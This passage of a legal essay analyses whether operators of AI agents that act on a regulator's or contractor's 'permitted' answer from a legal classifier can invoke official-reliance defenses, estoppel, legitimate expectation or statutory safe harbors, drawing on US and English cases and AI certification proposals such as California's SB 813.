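For the agency's own classifier, the case will probably depend on whether the reliance was reasonable. A prosecutor could argue that software is not an official, but the Code also covers interpretations by a public "body", and the chemical company relied on published regulations, not on a conversation with an officer. A harder problem arises because an AI agent may have more legal information than the classifier it consults. Suppose the retailer's agent had already found a court decision holding that a past purchase is not consent. Chin and colleagues found no cases on defendants who knew that official advice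 was wrong, but they think such defendants should not be able to use the defense. The question is closer if the agent only had doubts. Expecting it to overrule the agency would go further than *Raley* did, although it might be reasonable to expect it to ask again and mention the decision.

If a certified contractor gave the answer, the defense depends on whether the contractor counts as a government official. The closest precedents concern federally licensed gun dealers who wrongly told customers that they could own guns. The Ninth Circuit has let defendants rely on such dealers, but other federal appeals courts have mostly refused, because a license to sell guns does not make a private business a government official. Defendants who relied on a contractor might do better, since the contractor's job would be to answer legal questions. The Fifth Circuit, for instance, leaves open the possibility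 of relying on an agent whom the federal government has authorized to give the advice.

The wording of the certificate could therefore be decisive. A contractor that the agency has appointed to answer on its behalf has a much better claim to count as an official than one that has only passed an accuracy test, which looks much like a gun dealer. Several courts accept apparent authority, meaning that the official reasonably seemed entitled to give the advice. Chin and colleagues argue that all courts should, because no official has actual authority to permit a crime. But the courts that accept it were mostly considering real government employees, so an agency's seal on a contractor's website may not be enough.

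A wholly private classifier does not satisfy the first element, however accurate it is. New Jersey has a separate defense that might still apply, for people who diligently pursue "all means available" to find out what the law requires and reasonably conclude that their conduct is legal. Consulting a good private classifier could be part of that effort, but probably would not be enough on its own. Elsewhere, the retailer would have to rely on the rules for private advice, which are usually less generous.

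### Probabilities and disclaimers

A classifier might answer "97% likely to be lawful" instead of "permitted". This answer is a forecast of what a court would decide, and it leaves a 3% chance that the act is a crime, so it is hard to treat it as a statement that the conduct was legal. In *United States v. Laub* (1967), a case about travel to Cuba, the Supreme Court described the defense as protecting reliance on an "authoritative assurance" that no punishment would follow, and a probability is a weak assurance.

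Many classifiers calculate a score internally and show only the label. *Cox* suggests that only the label matters in such cases, since the police chief's uncommunicated intentions made no difference. An agency that reports a score of 0.97 only as "permitted" has therefore probably made a statement of law, but it probably has not if it passes on the score. Unfortunately, this gives operators a reason to prefer the less informative answer. A legislature could avoid the problem by providing that any score above a published threshold counts as permission.

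Disclaimers also vary in how much they weaken the defense. A notice that only courts can settle what the law means should not defeat it, because that is true of every agency's interpretation, including the Corps of Engineers' regulations. A notice attached to the answer itself, warning operators not to act on it, would make reliance much harder to justify. The effect of a sentence buried in the terms of service would be somewhere between the two. The wording of the statement matters too. One of the Corps' regulations described its enforcement as aimed "principally" at refuse that harmed navigation, which did not amount to a promise that other refuse was legal. The U.S. Supreme Court still let the company try to prove that it had been misled. *Lévis* supports the opposite result, so it would be risky to rely on an answer such as "regulators rarely pursue this."

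### Who relied, if no human read the answer?

The Code requires a belief that the conduct was legal, and every version of the defense requires actual reliance. In the retailer's case, the defendant is the retailer, but the agent read the answer and sent the messages, and no employee knew about either until later.

One solution is to look at what the retailer's managers decided beforehand. If they set up the agent to act only on a "permitted" answer, they relied on the classifier in general, much as a company relies on its legal department without reading every memo. This approach works less well if the agent consulted the classifier on its own initiative and the managers had never heard of the classifier.

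Another solution is to treat the agent's reliance as the retailer's own. If the law convicts the retailer by attributing the agent's act to it, ignoring the agent's reason for acting seems unfair. But the law should then also attribute to the retailer all the information the agent had, including any court decision it had found and disregarded. Courts have not settled this issue, but a statute could do so in one sentence.

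Reliance on a "permitted" answer may be easier to prove or disprove for an agent than for a person. A human defendant can only testify that they would have held back if the official had said no. If the operator has preserved the agent's version and settings, an expert could replace the answer with "forbidden" and rerun the agent. If the agent still takes the same action in most runs, the claim of reliance looks weak.

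### Arguments for and against the defense

The case for the defense, like the case for safe harbors, rests mainly on fair warning. Punishing people who followed the responsible agency's answer would also deter only people who ask. Holmes's argument for the ignorance rule supports this exception to it, because the defense rewards people for finding out what the law is. The state is also at fault, since it caused the mistake it would be punishing. Chin and colleagues add that without the defense, a corrupt government could advise its opponents to do something illegal and then imprison them for it.

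Opponents worry that when an official's careless answer prevents punishment, the agency has in practice suspended a rule that only the legislature could repeal. Justice Hugo Black objected in his *Cox* dissent that a police chief cannot authorize violations of the state's criminal laws. The usual reply is that the rule does not change, because the defense covers only past acts by people who reasonably relied, and the agency can end it for the future by correcting its answer. *Cox* also excludes the most serious crimes, where reliance would rarely be reasonable.

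That reply is weaker for a classifier that many agents share. The Corps of Engineers' reading of the 1899 statute was also available to every factory on a navigable river, but the Corps published it, so prosecutors, courts and Congress could see it and object. A classifier's answers normally go only to the agent that asked. An agency that wants its answers to protect operators could publish them without the operators' names, so that outsiders have a chance to spot a mistaken "permitted" before most agents have acted on it.

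Some states limit the defense to written advice, presumably because defendants might invent conversations with officials. A classifier that keeps its own record of each exchange largely removes this worry. Operators could still shape their queries to get the answer they want, but the Ninth Circuit's requirement that the official knew all the relevant facts guards against this.

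## Why courts rarely hold a government to its wrong answer in civil cases

Reliance on an official statement is mainly a defense to criminal charges, but a regulator may seek a civil penalty instead. Suppose the retailer's agent consulted the regulator's classifier, and the regulator later demands $5 million for messages that the classifier permitted. The retailer will want to invoke estoppel, the rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else relied on to their detriment. Estoppel is familiar in disputes between private parties, but it almost always fails against the U.S. federal government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

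### The elements of estoppel

Someone who claims estoppel must show that they reasonably relied on the other side's statement and were worse off as a result. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) takes the detailed requirements from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law. The speaker must have made a definite misrepresentation and had reason to expect the other person to rely on it. Reliance is unreasonable if that person knew, or should have known, that the statement was misleading.

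A "permitted" answer is definite, and a regulator that offers a classifier to AI agents clearly expects them to act on its answers. The *Restatement* refers to misrepresentations of fact, whereas "permitted" is a statement about the law, but the Supreme Court did not decide any of its four main cases on the basis of that difference. Even a successful claim would bind only the regulator, so the customers could still sue.

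### Four claims that failed

In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told its local agent, a county committee, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the Corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. It had published those regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, about seven weeks before the farmers applied. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it ruled against the farmers five to four.

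In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold the government to a Social Security official's wrong answer. During a 15-minute conversation at a Social Security office, Hansen asked whether she could receive a benefit for mothers whose husbands had died. The official said she could not, and she left without filing a written application. When she learned the truth almost a year later, she applied and received 12 months of back payments, the most the law allowed. She also wanted the earlier payments she would have received if she had applied at the first meeting. The official had ignored a staff handbook that told him to recommend applying in writing, but the Court held that the handbook had no legal force. It also held that his errors fell short of "affirmative misconduct", which earlier cases had suggested might justify estoppel.

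In *Heckler*, the claimant was a nonprofit that provided home care. A federal grant already paid some of its employees' salaries, and the nonprofit wanted to know whether it could also claim those salaries from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. It asked Travelers, the private insurance company that handled its Medicare payments, and a manager there said yes. Travelers should have referred the question to the federal health department, but did not do so until 1977. The department disagreed with the manager. By then Medicare had overpaid the nonprofit $71,480, which the nonprofit had spent on expanding its services.

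All nine justices agreed that the government could recover the money. The nonprofit had lost only money it should never have received, and it had relied on spoken advice from a company with no authority to interpret the rules. The same reasoning about loss could limit the retailer's claim. If the text campaign earned a $60,000 profit and the regulator demanded only that sum, the retailer would be no worse off than if it had never sent the messages. A $5 million penalty would leave it $4.94 million worse off.

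Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, drove a school bus while receiving a federal disability pension. His pension would stop if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. Before working overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist about the limit. The specialist told him he would lose the pension only if he exceeded it two years in a row, and gave him an official form that said the same. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond exceeded the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

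The Court relied on different reasons in these cases, and some of them fit a classifier better than others.

### Officials cannot enlarge their own powers

In *Merrill*, the Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official lacks authority, even if the official doesn't know it. The county committee had no power to insure reseeded wheat, so its assurance had no legal effect. If such assurances were binding, officials could change the law by misdescribing it. The *Richmond* opinion gives the example of officials who dislike a new restriction on benefits and tell people it doesn't apply.

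This concern is probably stronger for a classifier. The official who misinformed Hansen affected one claim, but someone who controls a regulator's classifier could change its instructions and permit a forbidden practice for every agent that asks. Publishing the classifier's answers would make such a change easier to detect.

Taken literally, however, the rule would exclude every case in which an operator needs estoppel, because no regulator can authorize what a statute forbids. Under a narrower version, a court would ask only whether the regulator had authorized the classifier to answer the kind of question at issue. That version would still defeat a claim based on a classifier that the regulator had built for another purpose.

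*Heckler* is the closest of the four cases to that of a classifier run by a certified contractor. Travelers was a private company working for the government, but the Court called it a "mere conduit" that could pass on official guidance but not settle doubtful points. The nonprofit should have known this from the rules governing Medicare. The appeals court had thought the nonprofit could not approach the department directly, but the Supreme Court replied that the nonprofit could at least have asked Travelers to pass the question on.

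A contractor's terms should therefore state which questions it can settle. If the contractor can only repeat existing guidance, an agent with a doubtful question should ask it to consult the regulator. A retailer whose agent accepted a "permitted" answer without making that request would be in much the same position as the nonprofit.

### People are expected to know the published law

The Court also held in *Merrill* that publishing a regulation in the Federal Register gives everyone legal notice of it, whether or not they have read it. Justice Robert Jackson found this absurd and wrote in dissent that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Federal Register would never have time to plant crops, and probably would not understand the regulations anyway.

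AI agents weaken the first half of Jackson's objection. The retailer's agent can search the published regulations almost as quickly as it can query a classifier. When the text plainly answers the question, as it did for reseeded wheat, it seems fair to expect the agent to check. Checking the current statute would also have revealed the mistake in Richmond's form.

The second half of the objection still matters when the text is unclear. An agent could read the whole rule on advertising messages without learning whether a past purchase counts as consent. A state that built a classifier to replace that reading then has little ground for telling the agent that it should have read the statute, and even less if the state required agents to use the classifier.

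The nonprofit's question in *Heckler* was also doubtful, but the justices held that the government does not have to anticipate every problem in a complex program, and that the lack of a clear official answer did not justify relying on a wrong one. However, the nonprofit could have asked the department itself. If the regulator presents its classifier's answer as final, the retailer has nobody better to ask. A federal appeals court was more forgiving in *Portmann v. United States*, a dispute over insurance for film materials. It rejected the claimant's reading of the insurance rules but counted in her favor that a layperson could reasonably have read them that way.

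A sensible rule would hold operators to the plain text of the law when their agents could have checked it, and let them rely on the state's classifier where the text doesn't settle the question. Civil courts would still be stricter than criminal courts, which may excuse a mistake that a competent lawyer would have caught.

The Court's objection to spoken advice in *Heckler* applies only partly to a classifier. Besides guarding against fraud, writing makes an official think about the answer and allows others to review it. A stored "permitted" answer may have had no human author or reviewer. Regular audits would bring it closer to the written advice the justices had in mind. Even then, writing might not be enough, since Richmond lost despite having an official form.

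### Only Congress can spend public money

The Court in *Richmond* relied mainly on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which forbids payments from the Treasury unless Congress has authorized them by law. Congress had funded disability pensions only on the terms in the statute, and Richmond did not meet those terms, so the Court concluded that it could not order the payment, however unfair the result. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that Congress expects officials to run its programs fairly, so paying Richmond would have been consistent with the appropriation.

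This ground would clearly apply to a classifier that answers questions about benefits. If an agent asks whether its operator may claim a federal farm subsidy and the classifier wrongly answers "permitted", the operator still has no right to the money.

A fine is paid to the Treasury, so if a court cancels the retailer's penalty before the retailer has paid it, no public money is spent. In *Richmond*, the justices declined the government's request for a flat rule against estoppel, and they did not decide whether "extreme circumstances" could justify estoppel in a case that involves no payment from the Treasury. In *Hansen*, the Court had already distinguished some lower-court decisions because estoppel in those cases did not threaten public funds.

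Justice Byron White's separate opinion in *Richmond* gives the retailer another argument. In the prosecution of the Pennsylvania chemical company, he wrote, the courts were only stopping the government from using a power that it was free not to use, whereas Richmond wanted a court to make officials violate a statute. The retailer's case looks more like the chemical company's if the regulator can choose whether to seek a penalty, and more like Richmond's if the statute requires a penalty for every violation.

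The retailer should raise the argument before it pays. The *Richmond* opinion cites an 1877 decision holding that even a presidential pardon cannot return money that has reached the Treasury. It also quotes a different rule for claims to recover money the government "improperly exacted", but it is unclear whether that rule would cover a penalty for a real violation.

Getting past the Appropriations Clause would not be enough to win the case, because the rules about officials' powers and published law apply to fines as well as benefits. *209. Estoppel*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for civil cases, gives the general rule that estoppel can't stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if someone suffers hardship.

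Some lower courts allow exceptions. The legal research company Alexi, in *What are the elements of estoppel*, reproduces a test that the Ninth Circuit applied in 1991. Besides the ordinary elements, the test requires affirmative misconduct, which means more than negligence, and an injustice serious enough to outweigh the damage to the public interest. A $5 million penalty for following the regulator's answer might be a serious enough injustice. A classifier's mistake probably isn't affirmative misconduct, though a court might decide otherwise if the regulator knew that its classifier was permitting illegal campaigns and left it running.

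The Court also worried in *Richmond* that the government might give less advice if it had to stand by its employees' statements, and that people who could not afford lawyers would suffer most. A regulator could react the same way by shutting down its classifier or making it block more. But the justices were concerned about hundreds of thousands of employees, who could not be expected to give perfect answers. A regulator can test one classifier before release and withhold it from areas where it performs badly.

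Marshall thought the fear of expensive claims was exaggerated, since estoppel had been possible for almost 30 years without noticeable cost. That experience may not apply to a classifier, because one wrong answer could produce a thousand claims at once. Congress can avoid these difficulties by passing a law, as it did in 1989 for people who, like Hansen, applied late for benefits because an official had misinformed them.

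### Legitimate expectation in English law

English courts do not apply estoppel to public bodies either, according to *Rowland v Environment Agency*, an Estates Gazette report of a trial about the River Thames. They instead use a doctrine called legitimate expectation. A public body that makes a clear promise or follows a settled practice may not go back on it if that would be unfair to someone who relied on it, provided that anyone who asked for the promise was open about the facts.

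Claims often fail because the promise was unclear or was never made. In 2025 the High Court heard a parish council's claim that a local politician had promised to keep a new path out of a village if the residents opposed it. Streeten and Feeney's *Cross-examination in judicial review* reports that five witnesses gave evidence. The legal publisher Lexis+ reports that the judge required a particularly clear promise and thought it unlikely that the politician had made one. In *George Martin & Ors v The Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026), the court found that the claimants never had a legitimate expectation of the consultation they wanted. A retailer with a stored "permitted" answer would have less trouble showing that a clear promise was made.

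It would have more trouble with the traditional rule that the authority must have had the power both to make the promise and to keep it. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Rowland v Environment Agency* (2003). Josie Rowland owned a riverside house and the bed of Hedsor Water, a bend in the Thames. For many years, the river authorities had treated the bend as private and put up notices saying so. In 2001 the Environment Agency announced that the public still had a right to navigate it, which Parliament had declared in 1885.

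All three judges accepted that Rowland had a legitimate expectation of privacy, even though the Agency had no power to make the water private. But they would not order the Agency to act against a statute. She won only a declaration that the Agency must take the earlier assumption into account when using its powers. *Remedies where giving effect to a legitimate expectation would be ultra vires* (39 Essex Chambers, 2021) recounts that Lord Justice May called the outcome unjust but thought precedent left him no choice. Lord Justice Mance thought European human rights cases meant that a lack of power no longer automatically defeated such claims. Those cases had awarded compensation, which Rowland had not requested.

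Boaters on the Thames resemble the retailer's customers, because an authority's mistake should not deprive either group of a right that Parliament gave them. But Rowland wanted to keep the public off the water in future, while the retailer only wants to avoid a penalty for past messages. A regulator with discretion could drop the penalty without taking away the customers' claims. Following *Rowland*, an English court might at least require the regulator to consider its own classifier's answer when deciding whether to penalize the retailer, and by how much.

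Someone who relied on a government's wrong answer may have a better chance when the obstacle is a regulation rather than an Act of Parliament. 39 Essex Chambers, two of whose barristers acted for the claimant, describes a 2020 dispute in which the energy regulator Ofgem had approved a company's arrangement for receiving heating subsidies. Ofgem paid out tens of millions of pounds over about four years before deciding that the arrangement broke the regulations. A judge found it arguable that Ofgem had to keep paying, so this claim, unlike Richmond's, passed its first stage even though it sought public money. The parties settled before a full hearing.

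English courts do enforce promises that lie within an authority's powers. In September 2025, the Upper Tribunal ordered the Home Office to grant refugee status to HI, a Palestinian citizen of Israel. The day before his appeal hearing, officials had told his lawyers they would grant him that status, subject to security checks. He did not contest the tribunal's decision to end his appeal. Another official later judged his claim weak, and the Home Office refused it. In December 2025, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, according to *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an article by Maggs and Talbot from the chambers that represented HI.

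The Upper Tribunal held that one official's disagreement with another did not justify breaking the promise, although a clear and obvious mistake might have. A state classifier could therefore bind an English agency on matters within its discretion, such as whether to accept a late application. Installing a new model that would have answered differently would probably not, by itself, justify going back on the old answer. The agency has no such discretion over what a statute means, so a retailer that relied on a wrong "permitted" answer would still have to overcome *Rowland*.

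## Statutes that protect those who followed an answer

Courts are reluctant to hold a government to its wrong answer in civil cases, but a legislature can decide in advance how much protection such an answer gives. Several American statutes and regulations do this, and they differ mainly in how much liability they remove. The strongest protections end the whole case, so neither the government nor the victim recovers anything. Others cancel penalties but leave the underlying debt. Some only presume that an act was lawful until someone proves otherwise, and the weakest let a court treat the answer as evidence.

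### Answers that end the whole case

The U.S. Code's *Reliance in future on administrative rulings, etc* (2023), usually cited as section 259 of title 29, dates from 1947. It protects an employer that failed to pay the minimum wage or overtime from "any liability or punishment" if the employer proves that it relied in good faith on a written ruling, approval or interpretation from the right agency. This defense is "a bar to the action or proceeding", even if a court later decides that the ruling was invalid.

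In a made-up example, 100 warehouse workers each spend 10 minutes a day waiting for a security check. The agency tells their employer in writing that it need not pay for this time, and a court later holds that it must. At $20 an hour and 240 working days a year, each worker has lost $800 a year, and the employer keeps the combined $80,000.

Congress limited this broad protection by naming the officials whose answers count. Under the main federal wage law, only the Administrator of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division qualifies, so a local inspector's letter would probably not count. A classifier's answer probably would not either, unless the Administrator had formally adopted it. Employers may also rely on the agency's "administrative practice or enforcement policy" towards employers of their kind, even if it is unwritten. If the agency's own classifier had given thousands of employers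 the same answer, they could argue that the answer reflected such a practice.

The Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, gives them similar protection. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability*, section 1640 of title 15, normally makes a lender that breaks these rules pay the borrower's actual loss, legal costs and an extra sum, often twice the finance charge. Subsection (f) blocks all of this liability, as well as regulatory enforcement and criminal punishment, for anything "done or omitted in good faith in conformity with" an official interpretation. But it does not mention the section that lets borrowers cancel certain loans secured on their homes, so a borrower could perhaps still cancel.

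A lender can also escape liability under this Act for an unintentional error, such as a computer malfunction, if it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. This defense does not cover errors of legal judgment. A lender that misreads the rules therefore owes the borrower money unless it was following an official interpretation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the Act, expects to issue official interpretations only through its published commentary. Anyone may request one, and the Bureau publishes those it adopts in the Federal Register and then in the commentary. Every lender can then rely on them, whoever made the request. A private "permitted" answer to a single lender's agent would not count as an official interpretation.

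Section 1640(f) requires a lender to have conformed to the interpretation, but unlike section 259 it does not mention reliance. A similar rule for classifiers would largely avoid the question of who relied on an answer that no human read. The operator would only have to show that its agent acted in good faith and did what the published answer allowed.

### Relief from penalties only

People who receive wrong tax advice get less protection than section 259 provides. Under section 6404(f) of title 26 (U.S. Code, *Abatements*, 2012), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must cancel any penalty that results from "erroneous advice furnished to the taxpayer in writing" by an IRS employee acting officially. The taxpayer must have asked a specific question in writing, given adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply. The advice does not have to come from a named senior official,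 as it does under section 259.

The taxpayer still owes the tax itself. If a mistaken letter leads someone to underpay by $10,000 and the IRS adds a $2,000 penalty, the IRS cancels the penalty but the person still owes the $10,000. This leaves them roughly where correct advice would have. The IRS also removes the interest on any penalty it cancels, according to its *Penalty relief due to statutory exception*.

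Interest on unpaid tax falls under separate rules. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Ruling* describes a couple who owed more than $37,000 in extra tax after amending their 2020 return, plus about $5,400 in interest. They testified that an IRS agent had told them by phone that they would owe no interest. The court held that spoken advice was not binding. Interest is usually cancelled on the ground that an unreasonable IRS error or delay caused it, and the couple could not show that.

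Even written advice often falls outside section 6404(f). Fuller (2000), in *Request for Abatement of Penalties*, a memorandum from the IRS's legal office, considered five cases in which an officer had improperly agreed to cancel penalties. Some of the taxpayers had received a written promise that the penalties would be canceled if they paid their tax. Fuller concluded that the section did not apply to any of them. The promises came after the conduct that led to the penalties, so the taxpayers could not have relied on them when they acted. The promises also did not answer specific written requests or apply tax law to facts the taxpayers had submitted in writing.

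An agent that consults a classifier before acting, and keeps a record of the exchange, should have little trouble showing that it asked a specific question in time. The requirement to apply the law to the facts may be harder to meet, because a bare "permitted" does not show which facts the classifier considered or which rule it applied. A provider could solve this by returning the agent's description and the relevant rule with each answer.

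### A presumption that the act was lawful

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars American companies, and others whose securities trade in the United States, from bribing foreign officials. A company can ask the Justice Department for an opinion on whether a planned deal fits the department's current enforcement policy. If the opinion is favorable, the Department of Justice's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure* creates "a rebuttable presumption" that the conduct complies with the Act's bribery rules. The government can rebut this presumption by proving that a violation was more likely than not. A court must also consider whether the company gave the department accurate and complete information and stayed within the plan it described.

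Only a party to the deal may request an opinion, and the opinion protects only the parties that joined the request. The request must concern an actual deal, and the part in question must not have happened yet. The Department has 30 days to answer a complete request, and a party can rely only on a signed letter. A senior officer of the company must sign the request and certify that it is true and complete, so an AI agent could not use the procedure by itself.

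The opinion also has a narrow scope. According to the eCFR's *Effect of FCPA Opinion* (2026), it does not bind any other agency, apart from the presumption, and it does not affect the company's duties under other laws. FindLaw's *Scope of FCPA Opinion* (2025) reproduces a rule that the opinion addresses only the Department's present enforcement policy. That policy can change without any change to the statute. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the Department has continued to enforce the Act in 2026 while trying to drop some prominent prosecutions begun under the previous administration. Predicting whether a regulator would object is therefore a different task for a classifier from predicting whether a court would find the act legal.

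Companies have rarely used the procedure. The Department of Justice's *Summaries for Opinion and Review Procedure Releases* (2024) lists 65 releases between 1980 and 2023, or about three every two years. The wait, the paperwork and the need to reveal a doubtful deal to a prosecutor may discourage requests. A classifier would remove most of the wait, but companies might still hesitate to describe their plans to a body that could prosecute them.

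### An answer that counts as evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, consider protecting companies that use AI to comply with regulations. They call such systems "compliance-automating AI" and expect them to run safety tests, write reports and watch for incidents. Regulators would approve particular systems, and a company that used one properly would receive better treatment.

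In its weakest form, this treatment would make use of an approved system evidence that the company had complied. A court could give the evidence as much or as little weight as it liked, and all of the company's possible liabilities would remain. But O'Keefe and Frazier go further than this. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a shorter article on the same proposal, they suggest treating such use as "rebuttable evidence of substantive compliance". The longer paper offers three possible rewards:

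- fewer or less intrusive inspections
- a rebuttable presumption that the company complied while it was using the system
- a rule that proper use is conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits

The last option would almost completely bar claims by victims who can allege only negligence. It would protect the retailer less, because a company can break a rule requiring consent to advertising without being negligent. All three options require proper use of an approved system, but not a written answer about a particular act. A company that gave the system incomplete or misleading information would lose the protection.

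O'Keefe and Frazier also want several vendors to compete, so that none can charge excessive prices. But if the vendors' products decide whether acts are legal, operators could choose the most lenient product. Regulators would then have to hold all vendors to the same limit on wrong "permitted" answers and check that they complied.

### The retailer's case under each rule

Suppose the regulator itself runs the classifier that the retailer's agent consulted, and the legislature has extended one of these kinds of protection to the classifier's answers about advertising. The agent disclosed every relevant fact and received a written "permitted" before it sent the 10,000 messages. The regulator now seeks the $5 million penalty, and every customer claims $10 in compensation, or $100,000 in total.

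The retailer has lost some of its records, and nobody can tell whether 2,000 of the customers ticked a box agreeing to advertising. The law normally requires the business to prove consent, so without any protection the retailer would be liable for all 10,000 messages.

| Protection | Penalty the retailer pays | Compensation the customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Complete bar | $0 | $0 |
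| Penalty relief | $0 | $100,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | $4,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Evidence only | Up to $5,000,000 | $100,000 |

With a complete bar, the retailer keeps any profit from the illegal campaign and its customers get nothing. With penalty relief, the retailer owes $100,000. If the campaign earned $60,000, as in the earlier example, the retailer loses $40,000 overall, which is unlikely to ruin it but enough to make it care whether the next "permitted" is correct.

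The presumption helps the retailer only with the 2,000 customers whose consent is uncertain, because the regulator and those customers would now have to prove that there was none. It doesn't help with the other 8,000, because the court has decided that a past purchase is not consent, and a presumption can't override a ruling that the act was illegal. With penalty relief, the retailer would pay $3.98 million less than under the presumption, and the customers would receive $20,000 more.

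This is a serious weakness in a safe harbor for wrong permits, since a permit counts as wrong only after someone has shown that the act was forbidden. A presumption is more useful earlier, when it may help a defendant persuade a regulator not to sue, or win a case in which the facts stay unclear.

If the answer is only evidence, a judge who can set the penalty might greatly reduce it for a retailer that asked first and told the truth. But if the statute fixes the penalty at $500 a message, the same evidence may make no difference. The customers receive their full compensation either way.

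Even a complete bar would not cover messages sent after the ruling, because the retailer could hardly claim to be relying on the old answer in good faith.

### Laws that approve AI systems

Recent proposals about AI have mostly concerned a different kind of approval. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the original version of California's SB 813, which offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection more narrowly, as a defense that developers could raise against certain civil claims.

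Legislators later rewrote the bill. By June 2026 it dealt with a state commission and AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The version the Assembly approved in August dealt with independent verification organizations instead. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a vote of 67 to 6, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the bill became law on September 9.

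The new law creates a framework for these organizations to assess the safety, risks and safeguards of AI models and systems (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). California is due to certify the organizations by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). After so many changes, a good assessment may not give developers the immunity proposed in 2025.

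Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with certain duties may rely on authorized codes of practice to show that they have met those duties, as O'Keefe and Frazier note. Following a code does not establish that everything a company's AI system later does is legal.

Approving any AI system is likewise different from approving an act. An assessor would certify the retailer's agent by testing it on many tasks and judging whether it usually behaves well. Approval of the text campaign would depend on who will receive the messages, what the messages contain and whether the recipients have consented. A certified agent can therefore still send illegal messages. The wage, credit, tax and bribery rules all protect people who followed an answer about particular conduct or a class of conduct, but the original SB 813 would have protected developers from claims over acts that no certifier had examined.

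A safe harbor for "permitted" answers could combine the two, with a regulator approving the classifier and the classifier then approving individual acts. But the regulator would be accepting some wrong permits in advance without knowing which ones. Elsewhere in their paper, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest delaying some AI regulations until a tool can tell which models they cover, with error rates of no more than 1% in each direction. If a legal classifier met the same standard and 100,000 of a million queried acts were forbidden, it could still permit up to 1,000 forbidden acts.

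An operator could not have known that its own permit was among those 1,000. This is a good reason to spare it a penalty, but a weaker reason to cancel the victims' claims. A legislature could reduce the number of victims by approving a classifier only for kinds of acts where forbidden plans are rare or the possible harm is small.

Approval also depends heavily on who grants it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Assessments can be expensive, and the money may come from the industry. Stan reports that an inquiry by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used $400,000 worth of AI processing, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. This does not show that METR was lenient, but a certifier that needs support from the companies it assesses may find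 it hard to refuse them a certificate. Under the original SB 813, a single undeserved certificate could have blocked claims from everyone the system later harmed.

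## When the government's answer comes from a machine

Government agencies already run software that tells people what the law allows. These tools serve people, not AI agents, but they are the closest working precedent for a state-run classifier because people act on their automatic answers, some of which are wrong. The statutes that protect people who followed official advice were mostly written for advice given by an official, so they rarely help anyone who relied on a machine.

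*Automated Agencies*, a 2023 article by Blank and Osofsky, reports on a study of these tools across the federal government. Blank and Osofsky did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. They looked most closely at the immigration service's Emma and the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant.

### How the two tools produce answers

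Emma is a chatbot that takes questions typed in ordinary words. It identifies the topic, displays an answer that staff have already approved and opens a relevant web page. By January 2020, about four years after its launch, Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries.

The Interactive Tax Assistant is a decision tree. The user picks a topic, such as whether medical costs are deductible, and answers preset questions. Each reply determines the next question, until the tool reaches a page headed "Answers". The tool had 55 topics in January 2021, and IRS officials told Blank and Osofsky that it received over five million visits in 2020, about twice the usual number.

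Neither tool composed its own answers at the time of the study, but an approved answer can still be wrong for the person reading it. One official nonetheless said that, because their agency's tool didn't compose its answers, its content could never be inaccurate and the worst it could do was pick the wrong topic.

### Mistakes in both directions

In one of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a permanent resident asks Emma whether she can leave the United States for eight months to care for a sick relative. Emma answers that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. This is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen. She would find that warning only by following a link that doesn't look important and reading the linked page.

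Emma's answers could also be too discouraging. During the pandemic, some permanent residents were stuck abroad for over a year. Emma's answer implied that their status was in danger and left out that border officers could use their discretion to readmit them, so some people may never have tried to return.

The tax tool made similar mistakes. It told users that artificial teeth were deductible without asking why the users needed them, although the law doesn't allow the deduction for purely cosmetic teeth. The tool can also make mistakes that hurt the taxpayer. In one example, the parents of a college swimmer ask whether her scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She has to stay eligible for swim meets and may have to help with fundraising, so they reply "all", and the tool answers that the scholarship is taxable. It never asks whether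 the college would cancel the scholarship if she couldn't compete, although the IRS ruled in 1977 that an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the college would not.

The scholarship answer is like a wrong block. The family will probably never discover the error, because the IRS has little reason to challenge people who pay too much. The artificial teeth answer is like a wrong permit, and an audit may expose the error years later.

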